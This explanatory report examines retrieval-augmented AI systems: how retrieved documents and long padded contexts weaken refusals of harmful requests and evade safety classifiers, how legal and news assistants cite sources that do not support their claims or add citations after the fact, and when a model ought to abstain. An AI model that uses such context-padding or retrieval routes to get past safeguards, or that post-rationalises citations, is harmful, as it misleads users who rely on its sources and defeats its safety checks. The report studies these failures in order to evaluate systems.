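Length may matter more when the context is much longer than a few passages. Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, padded harmful tasks with up to 200,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) of random text. The share of tasks refused rose from about 5 to 40 per cent with GPT-4.1-nano, fell by at least half from about 80 per cent with Grok 4 Fast, and stayed high with GPT-5. At that length Grok also failed at harmless tasks, so it may have refused less because it could no longer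 follow the task.

### Whether the corpus, the prompt or the judge explains the result

Even a trusted source like Wikipedia contains dangerous information. Indira Saravanan and Fraser found answers there to 987 harmful questions, 304 of them about explosives. Some of the rise in the Bloomberg experiment could therefore come from documents wrongly counted as safe. Automatic classifiers often make this mistake. Nawal and colleagues found that one, Llama Guard 3, flagged only 39.4 per cent of pages that directly enabled harmful acts. This objection applies less to pages that argue against an act, which still raised the scores of seven of the eight models.

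A personnel office's assistant has few documents about weapons, so questions about them would mostly retrieve unrelated passages. A chemical company's safety manuals are a greater concern because they discuss dangerous substances in detail, though for good reasons.

The prompt also changes when retrieval is on. Nawal and colleagues told the models to open a page and carry out the request "based on the content", which could encourage compliance. But the same wording with unrelated pages did not raise the score, so the wording alone cannot explain the effect. The average score was 2.44 when the model fetched the page before receiving the harmful request, and 2.66 when it fetched the page in response to the request. The researchers suggest that a model is less likely to refuse a request it has already begun to act on.

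Adding a safety reminder to the prompt helps some models. In *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) measured how often small models refused harmful requests. On one set of requests, Qwen 2.5 3B refused 96 per cent without retrieval, 68 per cent when it could search Wikipedia, and 84 per cent when it was also told to consider ethical and legal concerns. GPT-4o-mini's refusal rate fell from 96 to 85 per cent with Wikipedia, and the instructions did not raise it.

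In the Bloomberg experiment, the automatic judge agreed with a second judge 85 per cent of the time. Random errors would affect both conditions and could hardly explain the rise from 0.3 to 9.2 per cent. The judge might, however, make more mistakes on answers that discuss a dangerous subject than on plain refusals, and retrieval produces more such answers. Indira Saravanan and Fraser compared three judges, which flagged between 14 and 20 per cent of all answers. The judges disagreed strongly on some subjects, such as fraud, where one flagged 0.2 per cent of the answers and another flagged 16.2 per cent. The overall trends were still similar with all three, so the choice of judge affects the size of the effect more than its direction.

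Judges can also miss harm in long texts. *LongGuard* (2026) reports that safety classifiers detected 76 per cent of unsafe text at 250 tokens but only 25 per cent at 32,000, when researchers had surrounded it with more harmless text.

The effect is much smaller in some commercial models. With pages that warned against the act, Nawal and colleagues measured increases of 0.07 to 0.09 points for Claude Sonnet, o4-mini and GPT-4, but 0.39 and 0.61 for two Gemini models. Indira Saravanan and Fraser left out commercial models because asking their questions would break the providers' terms of service. None of these experiments covers the leading models of late 2026.

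### How many passages to include

Extra passages can also make ordinary answers less accurate. The most troublesome are distracting passages, which look relevant but do not contain the answer. A model asked when Abraham Lincoln was born may read that his eldest son, Robert, was born on 1 August 1843 and give that date.

Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, measure how distracting a passage is by showing it to a model with the question and telling the model to reply "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage lacks the answer. For a question *q* and an irrelevant passage *p*, the distracting effect is

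$$\text{DE}_q(p) = 1 - P(\text{NO-RESPONSE} \mid q, p)$$

The distracting effect is one minus the probability that the model declines to answer, so a 0.9 probability of declining gives an effect of 0.1.

Stronger retrievers and rerankers find more relevant passages, but Amiraz and colleagues found that the irrelevant ones they let through are also more distracting. A passage that misleads the reranker tends to mislead the language model too. Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025) found in *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?* that searches by meaning returned at least one highly distracting passage, with an effect above 0.8, among the top ten for more than 60 per cent of questions. Adding one such passage to a context that contained the answer lowered accuracy by about six percentage points.

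Distraction and context length usually increase together. *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading* (2026) tries to separate their effects using two small models. With only the correct passage, one of the models, Phi-2, gave exactly the expected answer to 52.5 per cent of questions. With 19 similar-looking passages added, this fell to 24.5 per cent. Replacing 15 of the 19 with less related passages of similar length raised it to 30.5 per cent. Distraction therefore accounts for at least 6 of the 28 points lost. The rest could come from length or from the four remaining similar-looking passages.

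Length by itself reduces accuracy. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) inserted irrelevant text between the facts a model needed and the question. With contexts of 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B could still recite the facts and question word for word in 970 of 1,000 cases, but its accuracy on the questions fell by 24.2 per cent. Inserting blank space instead of text also reduced accuracy, though GPT-4o lost only one percentage point on the same type of question with 30,000 blank tokens. GPT-4o's results on another test improved by up to 4 per cent when it first copied out the relevant facts and then answered from this shorter text.

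Retrieving more passages can help when the first ones lack the answer, but it may not improve the system's answers. *mRAG* (2025) describes a test with questions about images in which going from one passage to five raised the share of questions for which the system had retrieved the right passage from 66.4 to 80.8 per cent, while the share of correct answers fell slightly. However, retrieving fewer passages makes a poisoning attack easier.

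Unrelated passages also do harm, though less than distracting ones. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) tested seven reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average over 11 tests fell from 77.8 to 70.8 when it was given an unrelated document, and to 48.0 when it was given a misleading text that another model had written for the question. Retrieved passages are seldom written to mislead, so the larger drop is closer to a worst case.

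On one test, which measured social stereotypes, Gemini's score fell from 94.0 to 60.5 and DeepSeek-R1's from 93.0 to 33.7. Lee and colleagues attribute these drops to random text, but in their results the drops appear under misleading texts. With unrelated documents, Gemini scored 90.0 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 87.0.

### Where to put the best passage

In 2023 Nelson Liu and colleagues reported that models used information at the beginning or end of a long context better than information in the middle, an effect they called "lost in the middle". Engineers responded by placing the highest-ranked passages at the two ends.

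Cuconasu and colleagues found that the order of passages makes little difference in practice. When they moved one relevant passage among four barely distracting ones, Qwen 2.5 7B's accuracy varied between 79.0 and 82.7 per cent. When they used five passages returned by a real search, no arrangement was reliably better than a random order. Relevant and highly distracting passages both tend to rank near the top, so moving the top results to a favoured position helps the distracting passages as well as the relevant ones.

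Models also differ in which positions they favour. *Lost at the End* (2026) found that models that read both images and text favoured early passages. In five of six combinations of model and test, accuracy did not recover for passages at the end. Removing distracting passages is likely to help more than looking for the best order.

### When a passage contradicts the model's memory

RAG is useful only if the model accepts a correct passage that contradicts what it learned in training. Early experiments gave very different estimates of how often models do this. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares two of them. In 2021, Longpre and colleagues replaced a name in a passage and found that models still gave the answer learned in training 47 per cent of the time. In 2024, Xie and colleagues gave models a fluent text arguing for a different answer, and the models followed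 it 96 per cent of the time. The paper attributes the difference to the quality of the text, since a passage with one name swapped may contradict itself.

Accepting passages readily also makes a model easier to mislead. The same work cites a 2025 test by Sun and colleagues in which GPT-5.2 answered 89.2 per cent of questions correctly from memory, but only 33.7 per cent when the context contained a highly plausible contradiction. In *Sieve and Sage* (2026), altering a single document to contradict the right answer lowered a model's accuracy on medical exam questions from 35.1 to 22.8 per cent. But a model that always preferred its memory would ignore a new drug warning or a change of chief executive.

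*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that models were least likely to change their answers to match a passage when the facts change over time or are disputed. A test of a RAG system should therefore include questions whose answers changed after the model's training, and record both the old and new answers so that the operator can tell whether an error came from the model's memory or from a passage.

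### Testing the system that people will use

A model's safety score without retrieval is a poor guide to the safety of a retrieval system built on it. An and colleagues concluded that the safest model alone will probably be the safest with retrieval. Phi-4 fits that rule in Indira Saravanan and Fraser's experiment, but Qwen was the third safest of five models without documents and the least safe when the documents contained the answer. In An and colleagues' tests, attack prompts developed against a model alone worked less well against the same model with retrieval, so a system can resist a standard set of attacks and still be vulnerable to others.

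The operator needs to test the complete system with its own corpus and prompt, and repeat the test after changing the model or the number of retrieved passages. The harmful questions in the test should concern subjects the corpus covers. For the chemical company, that means asking how to misuse the substances in its manuals, since a standard list of questions might retrieve nothing relevant.

The test should also include any filter on the finished answers. In Nawal and colleagues' experiment, such a filter reduced the share of harmful answers with retrieval from 47.1 to 5.1 per cent. Without retrieval, the filtered model's share was 3.6 per cent. But the filter also wrongly flagged 21 to 25 per cent of harmless answers, which would make many assistants unusable.

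Finally, testers should record why the system refuses. When Phi-4 was asked, without documents, about a method of causing fatal car accidents, it replied that it could not help with a harmful request. With unrelated documents, it replied that they contained no information on the method. Both answers count as safe, but the second doesn't show that the model will still refuse after someone adds a document describing the method.

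## Citations that do not support the answer: legal research tools and news assistants

A system can retrieve the right passages and still cite the wrong one for a statement. Lawyers have good reason to watch for this error, because they must cite an authority for almost every claim they make in court, and the other side can look up the citation.

In 2023 and 2024, LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the two dominant legal research companies in the United States, told customers that RAG had largely solved the problem of hallucinations (false or invented statements). LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free linked legal citations", and a Thomson Reuters executive said that RAG reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero". Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested these claims in *Hallucination-Free?*.

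### The Stanford test

The researchers, most of them at Stanford University, publicly registered 202 legal questions in advance so that they could not later pick ones the tools got wrong. Of these, 80 were general research questions, including some from the American bar exam. Another 70 concerned law that had changed or that differs between courts, 30 asked for simple facts such as who wrote a judgment, and 22 contained a mistaken assumption.

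The researchers put the questions to three tools. Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research both search court decisions and statutes, while Ask Practical Law AI searches only articles by in-house lawyers at Thomson Reuters, which also owns Westlaw. For comparison, the researchers asked GPT-4 the same questions without search.

People with legal training scored every answer by hand. They counted an answer as accurate if it was correct and its sources supported it, and as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or a citation that did not support its claim. They counted refusals and correct answers without citations as incomplete. Another scorer, who had not seen the first scores, agreed with them on 85.4 per cent of a sample of 48 answers.

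| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Average length in words, without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 219 |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 350 |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 175 |

GPT-4 hallucinated more often than any of the three legal tools, so retrieval did help. Ask Practical Law AI had the same hallucination rate as Lexis+ AI only because it so often gave no usable answer. Excluding such incomplete answers, about 21 per cent of Lexis+ AI's answers were hallucinated, compared with roughly 45 per cent for each of the other two tools.

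One false statement was enough to fail a whole answer, so Westlaw's long answers were at a disadvantage. If Westlaw's tool had made errors at the same rate per word as Lexis+ AI, its hallucination rate would have been about 26 per cent, so length could explain roughly half of the gap between the two tools.

The tools also failed for different reasons. Magesh and colleagues compared the answers with the lists of documents each tool had retrieved. Poor retrieval contributed to 47 per cent of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations but only 20 per cent of Westlaw's. In 61 per cent of Westlaw's hallucinations, the model reasoned badly, often about a relevant case, and better search would do little to prevent these errors. The researchers could not see which parts of each document the model had read, so these shares are estimates.

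### The vendors' objections

The first version of the study, in May 2024, did not include Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. Thomson Reuters complained that the researchers had used Ask Practical Law AI for a purpose it was not built for, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024). LawSites' *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding that AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) added that the "nearly zero" remark was about AI-Assisted Research.

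The researchers replied that Thomson Reuters had refused them access to that product three times. The company then granted access, and the researchers added the product to the study within the month. It had the highest hallucination rate of the three tools.

Thomson Reuters next objected to the questions. Mike Dahn, Westlaw's head of product management, wrote in a company post that the study included types of question the company rarely or never sees. In the company's own tests, based on how customers use the tool, about 90 per cent of answers were accurate. Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024) compared this figure with Stanford's 42 per cent.

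Magesh and colleagues acknowledge that they chose difficult questions and did not try to estimate the error rate in everyday use. Only the vendors know what customers ask. But the tools hallucinated in every category, including the exam questions. Many of the difficult questions were about unclear or changing law, which is also when both companies' customers use research tools. Dahn's post does not include the company's test questions or explain what counted as accurate, so outsiders cannot check the 90 per cent figure.

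LexisNexis told Artificial Lawyer that its own data suggested a much lower hallucination rate, and that it had released an improved version in late April, just after the researchers finished testing Lexis+ AI. In *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses*, the company also said it had promised only that its linked citations were free of hallucinations, not that its answers would be perfect.

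That promise does not require the linked case to support the answer. Magesh and colleagues point out that a tool could keep it by linking every answer to *Brown v. Board of Education*, the Supreme Court's decision against segregated schools, whatever the question. The peer-reviewed version, *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), keeps the broader definition and reports the same rates.

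### Four ways a citation can fail

The first example below comes from a brief (a written argument to a court) described in LawSites' *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026). The other three are answers from the tools in the Stanford study.

| Failure | Example | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The source does not exist | The brief cited "Berg v. Knox Cnty." on when a judge must withdraw from a case | There is no such decision |
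| The source exists but does not contain the claim | Westlaw's tool cited *Robers v. United States* for the rule that a lender who receives the collateral has got back part of the loan | The Supreme Court decided the opposite |
| The source contains the claim but is no longer good authority for it | Lexis+ AI took the "undue burden" test for abortion laws from *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds* | The Supreme Court abandoned the test in 2022 |
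| The source supports only part of the claim | Ask Practical Law AI cited a rule of evidence for the claim that courts admit a dying person's last words in murder trials and could admit them in any case | The rule covers homicide prosecutions and civil cases only |

Software can find the first kind of failure by looking up each citation in a database of court decisions. The brief itself is the only document on Westlaw that cites the invented Berg decision, but a tool that searches briefs as well as decisions could retrieve the case from it and cite it again.

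Finding the second kind requires reading the source, not just looking for matching words. In one answer, Westlaw's tool reported that a court had recognised players' intellectual property rights in the online game Second Life. The judgment contains those words, but the court was describing what the defendant, the game's owner, had announced.

Legal databases mark overturned decisions with a warning symbol, but this can miss the third kind because the symbol applies to the whole document, not to each rule in it. *Reynolds* correctly had a positive symbol, since no court had overturned it. The outdated test came from an older case that the judges in *Reynolds* had described.

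A current source can also lack authority, for example because a lower court wrote it. Lexis+ AI told the researchers that one federal appeals court had not settled the test for a certain type of employment claim. It cited that court's own recent ruling on the point next to older rulings from lower courts, as if all the rulings carried equal weight.

Partial support is easy to miss because the reader finds something relevant in the source. Someone who looks up the rule on dying declarations sees the homicide prosecutions mentioned in the answer, and may not notice that the rule doesn't say "any case". Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial*, the researchers' own summary, suggests that a real source that doesn't support the claim may do more harm than an invented one. This is plausible because a lawyer who can't find a case knows at once that something is wrong.

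### Citation recall and citation precision

The Stanford researchers scored whole answers. To measure how well a system cites, evaluators usually score each statement and each citation:

$$\text{citation recall} = \frac{\text{statements with full support from their citations}}{\text{all statements}}$$

$$\text{citation precision} = \frac{\text{citations that support their statement}}{\text{all citations}}$$

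Citation recall is different from recall@k, which measures how much of the relevant material the search found. Suppose the company's assistant answers a question about parental leave in four sentences.

| Sentence | Cited sources | Support |
|---|---|---|
| "After a year's service, you get 20 weeks." | Current policy, staff guide | Both support it |
| "Before that, you get 8 weeks." | Current policy, policy of 2022 | The current policy supports it; the old one gives 12 weeks |
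| "You apply online, and your manager has to agree." | Application page | The page supports only the first half |
| "You can take the leave in two parts." | None | None |

Two of the four sentences have full support, so citation recall is 50 per cent. Three of the five citations fully support their sentences, so citation precision is 60 per cent. If evaluators also accept partial support, the application page counts too and precision rises to 80 per cent. Published figures are comparable only if the evaluators treated partial support the same way.

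A system can do well on one measure and badly on the other. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023), human raters examined early search engines that wrote answers with citations. NeevaAI backed up a larger share of its sentences than Bing Chat (citation recall of 67.6 per cent against 58.7), but more of its citations failed to support the sentences they were attached to (precision of 72.0 per cent against 89.5).

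Neither measure tests whether the answer is right. If the assistant replies "You get 12 weeks" and cites the 2022 policy, it scores 100 per cent on both. A developer can also raise recall by deleting every sentence without a citation, which would remove the fourth sentence even if it is true and the employee needs it.

Scores per statement also look better than scores per answer. If each statement has a 98 per cent chance of being fully supported, independently of the others, an answer with ten statements has an 18 per cent chance of containing at least one unsupported statement. A vendor could truthfully advertise the 98 per cent figure while a critic truthfully cites the 18 per cent figure. Evaluators increasingly use a language model to judge support, which is cheaper than using human raters, but the model also makes mistakes.

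### Citations added after the fact

A source can support a statement even if the model never relied on it. A model asked when a famous case was decided may give the year it learned in training, then link to a retrieved passage that happens to give the same year. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call such a citation correct but unfaithful, and the practice post-rationalisation. Up to 57 per cent of citations in their experiment were unfaithful, though the rate will depend on how much the model learned about the subject in training.

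A reader who only wants to confirm the year can still use an unfaithful citation. But if the source changes, a model that answers from memory may cite the new document for its outdated answer.

Testers can check whether an answer came from the cited source by changing a fact in a copy of that source. If they change "8 weeks" to "9 weeks" in the policy and the answer stays at 8, the model did not take the figure from that passage. It might have taken it from another passage, so they need to change the figure in every passage that states it.

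Some systems may be designed to add citations after writing the answer. Magesh and colleagues suspect this of Westlaw's tool, because it repeatedly stated rules from overturned cases without citing those cases. In one answer about the powers of courts, it cited a general rule correctly and then added an exception with no citation. The exception came from a Missouri decision that the state's supreme court had overruled. The overruled decision appeared only in the search results below the answer.

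The researchers think the tool writes its statements first, then adds citations and leaves out any case with a warning symbol. Thomson Reuters had published little about how the tool works, so this remains a guess. If they are right, the filter kept the false statement and removed the one clue that would have exposed it. A safer design would delete the statement along with the citation, or show the case with its warning.

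### Legal tools since 2024

The products in the Stanford study now have successors. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* notes that LexisNexis released Protégé in January 2025 and Westlaw released a new version of its assistant, CoCounsel, that August.

Newer comparisons are more favourable to AI, but they leave out these two products. For its *VLAIR* (2025), the benchmarking company Vals AI put 200 questions from law firms to ChatGPT, three smaller legal tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and lawyers working without generative AI. Other lawyers and law librarians scored the answers without knowing who had written them. Accuracy made up half of the score, the quality of the cited sources 40 per cent and presentation the rest. The AI products scored between 74 and 78 per cent, and the lawyers scored 69 per cent.

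LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) took its headline from that result. The lawyers probably scored lower partly because of their style, since they wrote shorter answers that left out points on the scoring sheet. But they received fewer scores of zero than the AI products.

ChatGPT was as accurate as the legal tools, at 80 per cent, but scored six points lower on average for its sources. A specialised legal database therefore seems to improve the citations more than the answers. The source score does not measure how many citations were false, because an answer could earn one point out of three even if some of its citations did not support it.

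Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* reports that all the market leaders are missing from the study. Vals AI lets vendors withdraw their products before publication, and some that had signed up for an earlier round declined to take part once legal research became a separate study. A vendor that expects a poor result has good reason to withdraw or not take part, so the published scores may make the industry's tools look better than they are.

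Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (2026), updated in August, tests general models that search case law and the web as agents. The top model, Claude Opus 5, met 90.58 per cent of the requirements lawyers set for the answers, weighted by importance, but met all of them on only 55.29 per cent of the questions. A typical question had about nine requirements, so an answer could be mostly right and still lack something a client needed to know.

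The results also suggest that judging whether a rule is still valid has become less of a problem. Across the models, 27.3 per cent of answers to questions that depended on this met every requirement, close to the overall 28.4 per cent. The share fell to 20.7 per cent when the model had to reconcile conflicting authorities. The tools in the Stanford study had already struggled to decide which of several real sources prevails. Every model also wrote longer answers than the lawyers' reference answers, which averaged 536 words, and most cited more sources, which gave readers more to check.

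The best-documented evidence of failure for CoCounsel itself comes from *United States v. Farris* (2026), in which the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, examined two briefs that a lawyer's office had drafted with it. The first sign that the office had used the tool was a file name, "CoCounsel Skill Results". All the authorities in the disputed passages were real, but three quotations attributed to them did not appear in the sources or anywhere else the judges looked. The briefs also claimed that the court had reversed a longer sentence in an earlier case, when the court had upheld that sentence.

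The lawyer, who had practised for 40 years, admitted that the AI had produced the quotations and that he had not checked them properly. The court refused to pay him, removed him from the case and referred him for possible discipline. It said that the authorities being real was no excuse, and cited the Stanford study as a warning about tools from trusted vendors.

One case shows that the problem persisted in the newer product, but not how often it occurs. Thomson Reuters, the vendor, describes a later version of CoCounsel that validates citations as it works (Thomson Reuters, 2026), but lawyers would need an independent test to know how well it does this.

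### News assistants

News readers have less training than lawyers in checking sources, and less reason to do so. The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, examined answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the largest study of news citations. The study covers 22 broadcasters in 18 countries and 14 languages. Their journalists assessed more than 3,000 answers to questions about the news, according to a summary by Spielwarenmesse.

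The press release, EBU (2025), reports at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, with missing, misleading or wrong attributions in 31 per cent of answers. Major factual errors appeared in 20 per cent.

Gemini accounts for much of the overall rate of significant sourcing problems. In the full report, the EBU and BBC give its rate as 72 per cent, while the other three assistants were each below 25 per cent. If all four supplied equal numbers of answers, the other three averaged about 17 per cent. The separate figures were more useful than the average for choosing an assistant at the time.

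These rates are not comparable with citation precision, because an answer with no source counts as a sourcing problem in the EBU study but does not affect citation precision, which only assesses the citations an answer contains. The journalists also worked for organisations that compete with AI assistants for readers, and had to decide what counted as "significant". That may have made them strict, although it would not explain why Gemini did much worse than the other assistants.

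Broadcasters worry most about answers that attribute a false claim to them, because readers may blame the broadcaster. An assistant can name a reliable source and still misreport it, so choosing better web sources does not prevent this.

The assistants seem to have improved during 2025. ASIS International reports that 51 per cent of answers had significant problems in a BBC study that February, compared with 37 per cent in the later one. The later study's overall figure was 45 per cent, so the 37 per cent presumably covers only answers comparable with the BBC's earlier test. Companies have since replaced many of the models. According to DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, the EBU was looking for ways to repeat the study regularly, which would show whether the improvement has continued.

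### Who checks the links

A citation protects readers only if some of them open it. The EBU and BBC cite separate BBC research in which many people said they trusted AI assistants to be accurate, but this does not show whether citations caused that trust. To find out, researchers could show people the same answer with supporting links, irrelevant links or no links, then record how much each group believes and which links they open. If people believe the answer as readily with irrelevant links as with supporting ones, and more readily than with none, then citations raise trust even when they do not support the answer. Magesh and colleagues warn that this can happen, but they tested only the tools, not their users.

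By October 2025, Vals AI had counted more than 370 reported cases worldwide in which lawyers and others filed AI-written documents with invented citations or faulty legal analysis. In the case with the Berg citation, Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog's *Sixth Circuit Sanctions Attorneys for Fake Citations* counts more than 24 fake citations. Lawyers who open every link and correct the errors do not appear in such records, so one cannot tell from these cases what share of lawyers check.

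Dahn argued that customers can usually spot inaccurate answers quickly by using the listed references and Westlaw's warning symbols. This check works for an overturned case, but the *Reynolds* answer would have passed it in a rival's product. Stanford HAI also cites the law firm Paul Weiss, which tested an AI product for nearly a year and a half without getting firm measurements. Checking the output took so much effort that any time saved was hard to measure.

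Software can do some of the checking. A simple text search would have found that the three quotations in *Farris* were missing from their sources, but not that the briefs reported the opposite of an earlier case's actual outcome. LexisNexis does not link a citation that it cannot match to its database, which is useful to a lawyer who knows what a missing link means.

Showing the supporting passage beside each statement would save readers from searching a long document, but a passage that is too short can mislead them. Lexis+ AI once described a Missouri law against sleeping on state land and cited a judgment that set out the law but, further on, struck it down. A two-line extract describing the law would have made the answer look well supported, so a legal tool should show the court's decision next to the extract.

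## When the documents do not contain the answer: the sufficient-context study

No citation can support an answer that the corpus does not contain. When the employee asks about leave for foster parents, the search still returns the nearest passages, which describe leave for other parents. The model then has to detect that these passages are on the right subject but do not contain the answer.

In *Sufficient Context* (2024), Joren, Zhang and colleagues tested how well models do this. The team, from Google and two American universities, presented the work at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025.

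### Relevant but insufficient

For a question *Q* and a context *C*, Joren and colleagues define sufficiency as follows:

$$C \text{ is sufficient for } Q \iff \text{some } A' \text{ is a plausible answer to } Q \text{ given the information in } C$$

Rashtchian and Juan (2025), in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, use the example of a question asking which laboratory housed room 404, the supposed source of the number in the "Page Not Found" error. A passage explaining what a 404 error means is highly relevant but insufficient, while one that places the room at CERN is sufficient, whether or not the story is true.

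Software can apply the definition to live questions because it does not require anyone to know the right answer. For the same reason, a sufficient context can be wrong. For example, the 2022 leave policy on its own is sufficient for the answer "12 weeks". A context that contains both policies is insufficient if nothing shows which is in force, because it supports two answers.

A small detail can determine whether the context is sufficient. "Ali lives in Paris" is not enough to answer which country Ali lives in, since there is also a Paris in Texas. The context becomes sufficient if it adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille.

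The researchers labelled 115 pairs of questions and contexts by hand and compared their labels with those of several automatic methods. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, given one worked example, agreed with 93 per cent of the human labels. A search for the words of the correct answer agreed with 81 per cent, but it works only if the answer is already known.

The sufficient-context study then used Gemini to label whether the contexts in three public collections were sufficient to answer the questions. FreshQA contains questions about facts that change, with web pages chosen by hand, and 77 per cent of its contexts were sufficient. In Musique and HotpotQA, whose questions often combine facts from several passages, the share was only about 45 per cent. A low score on these two collections is therefore weak evidence of how well a model uses its context, because more than half of the contexts lacked the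 answer.

### Wrong answers instead of none

In the hand-labelled set, 52 of the 115 contexts were insufficient. The models answered those questions as follows.

| Model | Wrong answers (of 52) | Declined to answer | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 21 | 26 | 5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19 | 28 | 5 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 18 | 29 | 5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 10 | 38 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 8 | 32 | 12 |

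Without sufficient context, the models gave wrong answers in 15 to 40 per cent of cases, compared with 3 to 25 per cent when the context was sufficient. But the set is small, and all five models date from 2024.

Retrieval also made the models less likely to decline. In one comparison, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84 per cent of questions without retrieval and 52 per cent with it, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100 to 19 per cent. Joren and colleagues suggest that any text on the subject makes a model more confident. Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma's wrong answers rose from 10.2 per cent without context to 66.1 per cent with insufficient context. That comparison probably exaggerates the effect, because the first figure appears to cover all questions and the second only those for which the search failed, which are likely to be harder.

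Training a model to admit ignorance is not straightforward either. The researchers trained a small model, Mistral 7B, on 2,000 answers, after changing 400 of them to "I don't know" for questions with insufficient context. On Musique, the trained model declined to answer 2.2 per cent of questions, down from 11.8 before training, and answered 74.8 per cent wrongly, up from 59.4. Training on the unaltered answers had stopped it declining at all, so the 400 changed answers only partly offset the effect of training.

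### The price of an error

Suppose an assistant receives 100 questions. The context is sufficient for 70 of them, and the assistant gets 90 per cent of those right. It is insufficient for the other 30, and guessing gets 20 per cent of those right.

| Policy | Right | Wrong | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 69 | 31 | 0 |
| Abstain on the 30 | 63 | 7 | 30 |

Abstaining gives up 6 right answers to avoid 24 wrong ones. If a right answer is worth 1 point, a wrong answer costs *c* points and an unanswered question counts as 0, abstaining is better when

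$$63 - 7c > 69 - 31c, \quad \text{or} \quad c > 0.25$$

In a pub quiz, a wrong answer might lose 0.1 points, and answering every question would score 65.9, compared with 62.3 for abstaining on some. For questions about drug doses, the penalty might be 5 points, and answering every question would score −86, compared with 28 for abstaining on some.

An unanswered question also carries a penalty if the user has to queue on a telephone line instead. If that penalty is *a*, the threshold rises to 0.25 + 1.25*a*. With *a* at 0.4, abstaining scores better only if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than 0.75 points.

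The threshold also depends on how accurate the guesses are. When Gemini 1.5 Pro answered without sufficient context in the hand-labelled set, it was right 5 times out of 26, close to the 20 per cent in the example. GPT-4o was right 12 times out of 20. At that accuracy, abstaining scores higher on average only if a wrong answer loses more than 1.5 points.

No check for sufficiency is perfect. If it mislabels 7 per cent of contexts in each direction, and its mistakes are unrelated to how hard the questions are, the assistant gives about 59 right answers and 8 wrong ones, and leaves 33 questions unanswered. The mislabelling does harm mainly by stopping the assistant from answering questions it could have answered.

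### Deciding when to answer

On the three public collections, the leading models were right for roughly 35 to 60 per cent of the questions with insufficient context. Some needed only a yes or no. In others, the passages supplied one fact and the model remembered the rest. A rule that always abstains on insufficient context would throw these answers away, so Joren and colleagues combine the sufficiency label with the model's own confidence:

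1. A smaller model labels the context as sufficient or insufficient.
2. The answering model estimates the probability that its answer is correct.
3. A simple statistical model, fitted to questions with known answers, uses both signals to predict whether the answer is wrong.
4. The system withholds the answer if the predicted risk exceeds a limit set by the operator.

A stricter limit lowers coverage, the share of questions the system answers, and should raise selective accuracy, the share of those answers that are correct. At equal coverage, adding the sufficiency label raised selective accuracy by 2 to 10 per cent compared with using confidence alone. For Gemini on HotpotQA, the gain was over 5 per cent when the system answered about 70 per cent of questions. There was no gain for Gemma on Musique, because it got so few questions right that its confidence already predicted most of the errors.

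The gain is useful but modest, and the method depends on a confidence estimate that can mislead. One common way to estimate confidence is to ask the model the same question several times and check whether the answers agree. Julka (2026), in *When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path*, shows that this check fails when every attempt reads the same wrong passages. One system was asked which pharaoh the temple in front of the Osireion in Egypt honours. It retrieved material about a neighbouring temple and answered "Ramesses II" all five times, but the right answer is Seti I. With ordinary embedding search, 59 per cent of the wrong answers showed no disagreement across attempts.

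Julka then accepted an answer only if the repeated answers agreed, the passages supported it and the retrieved material looked sound. Of the accepted answers, 91.9 per cent were correct, compared with 69.7 per cent of all answers, but the rule accepted only 7.7 per cent. On the scale above, with unanswered questions scored at 0, the rule scores higher than giving every answer once a wrong answer loses more than about 2.1 points. The scale does not account for lost users, however, and few would keep an assistant that left 92 out of 100 questions unanswered.

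### Models that guess and models that decline

Newer models still differ widely in how readily they guess. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test that began with 6,000 questions on 42 subjects. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers as a share of all questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 51 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort. A version of Grok 4.20 had a rate of 17 per cent in an earlier round.

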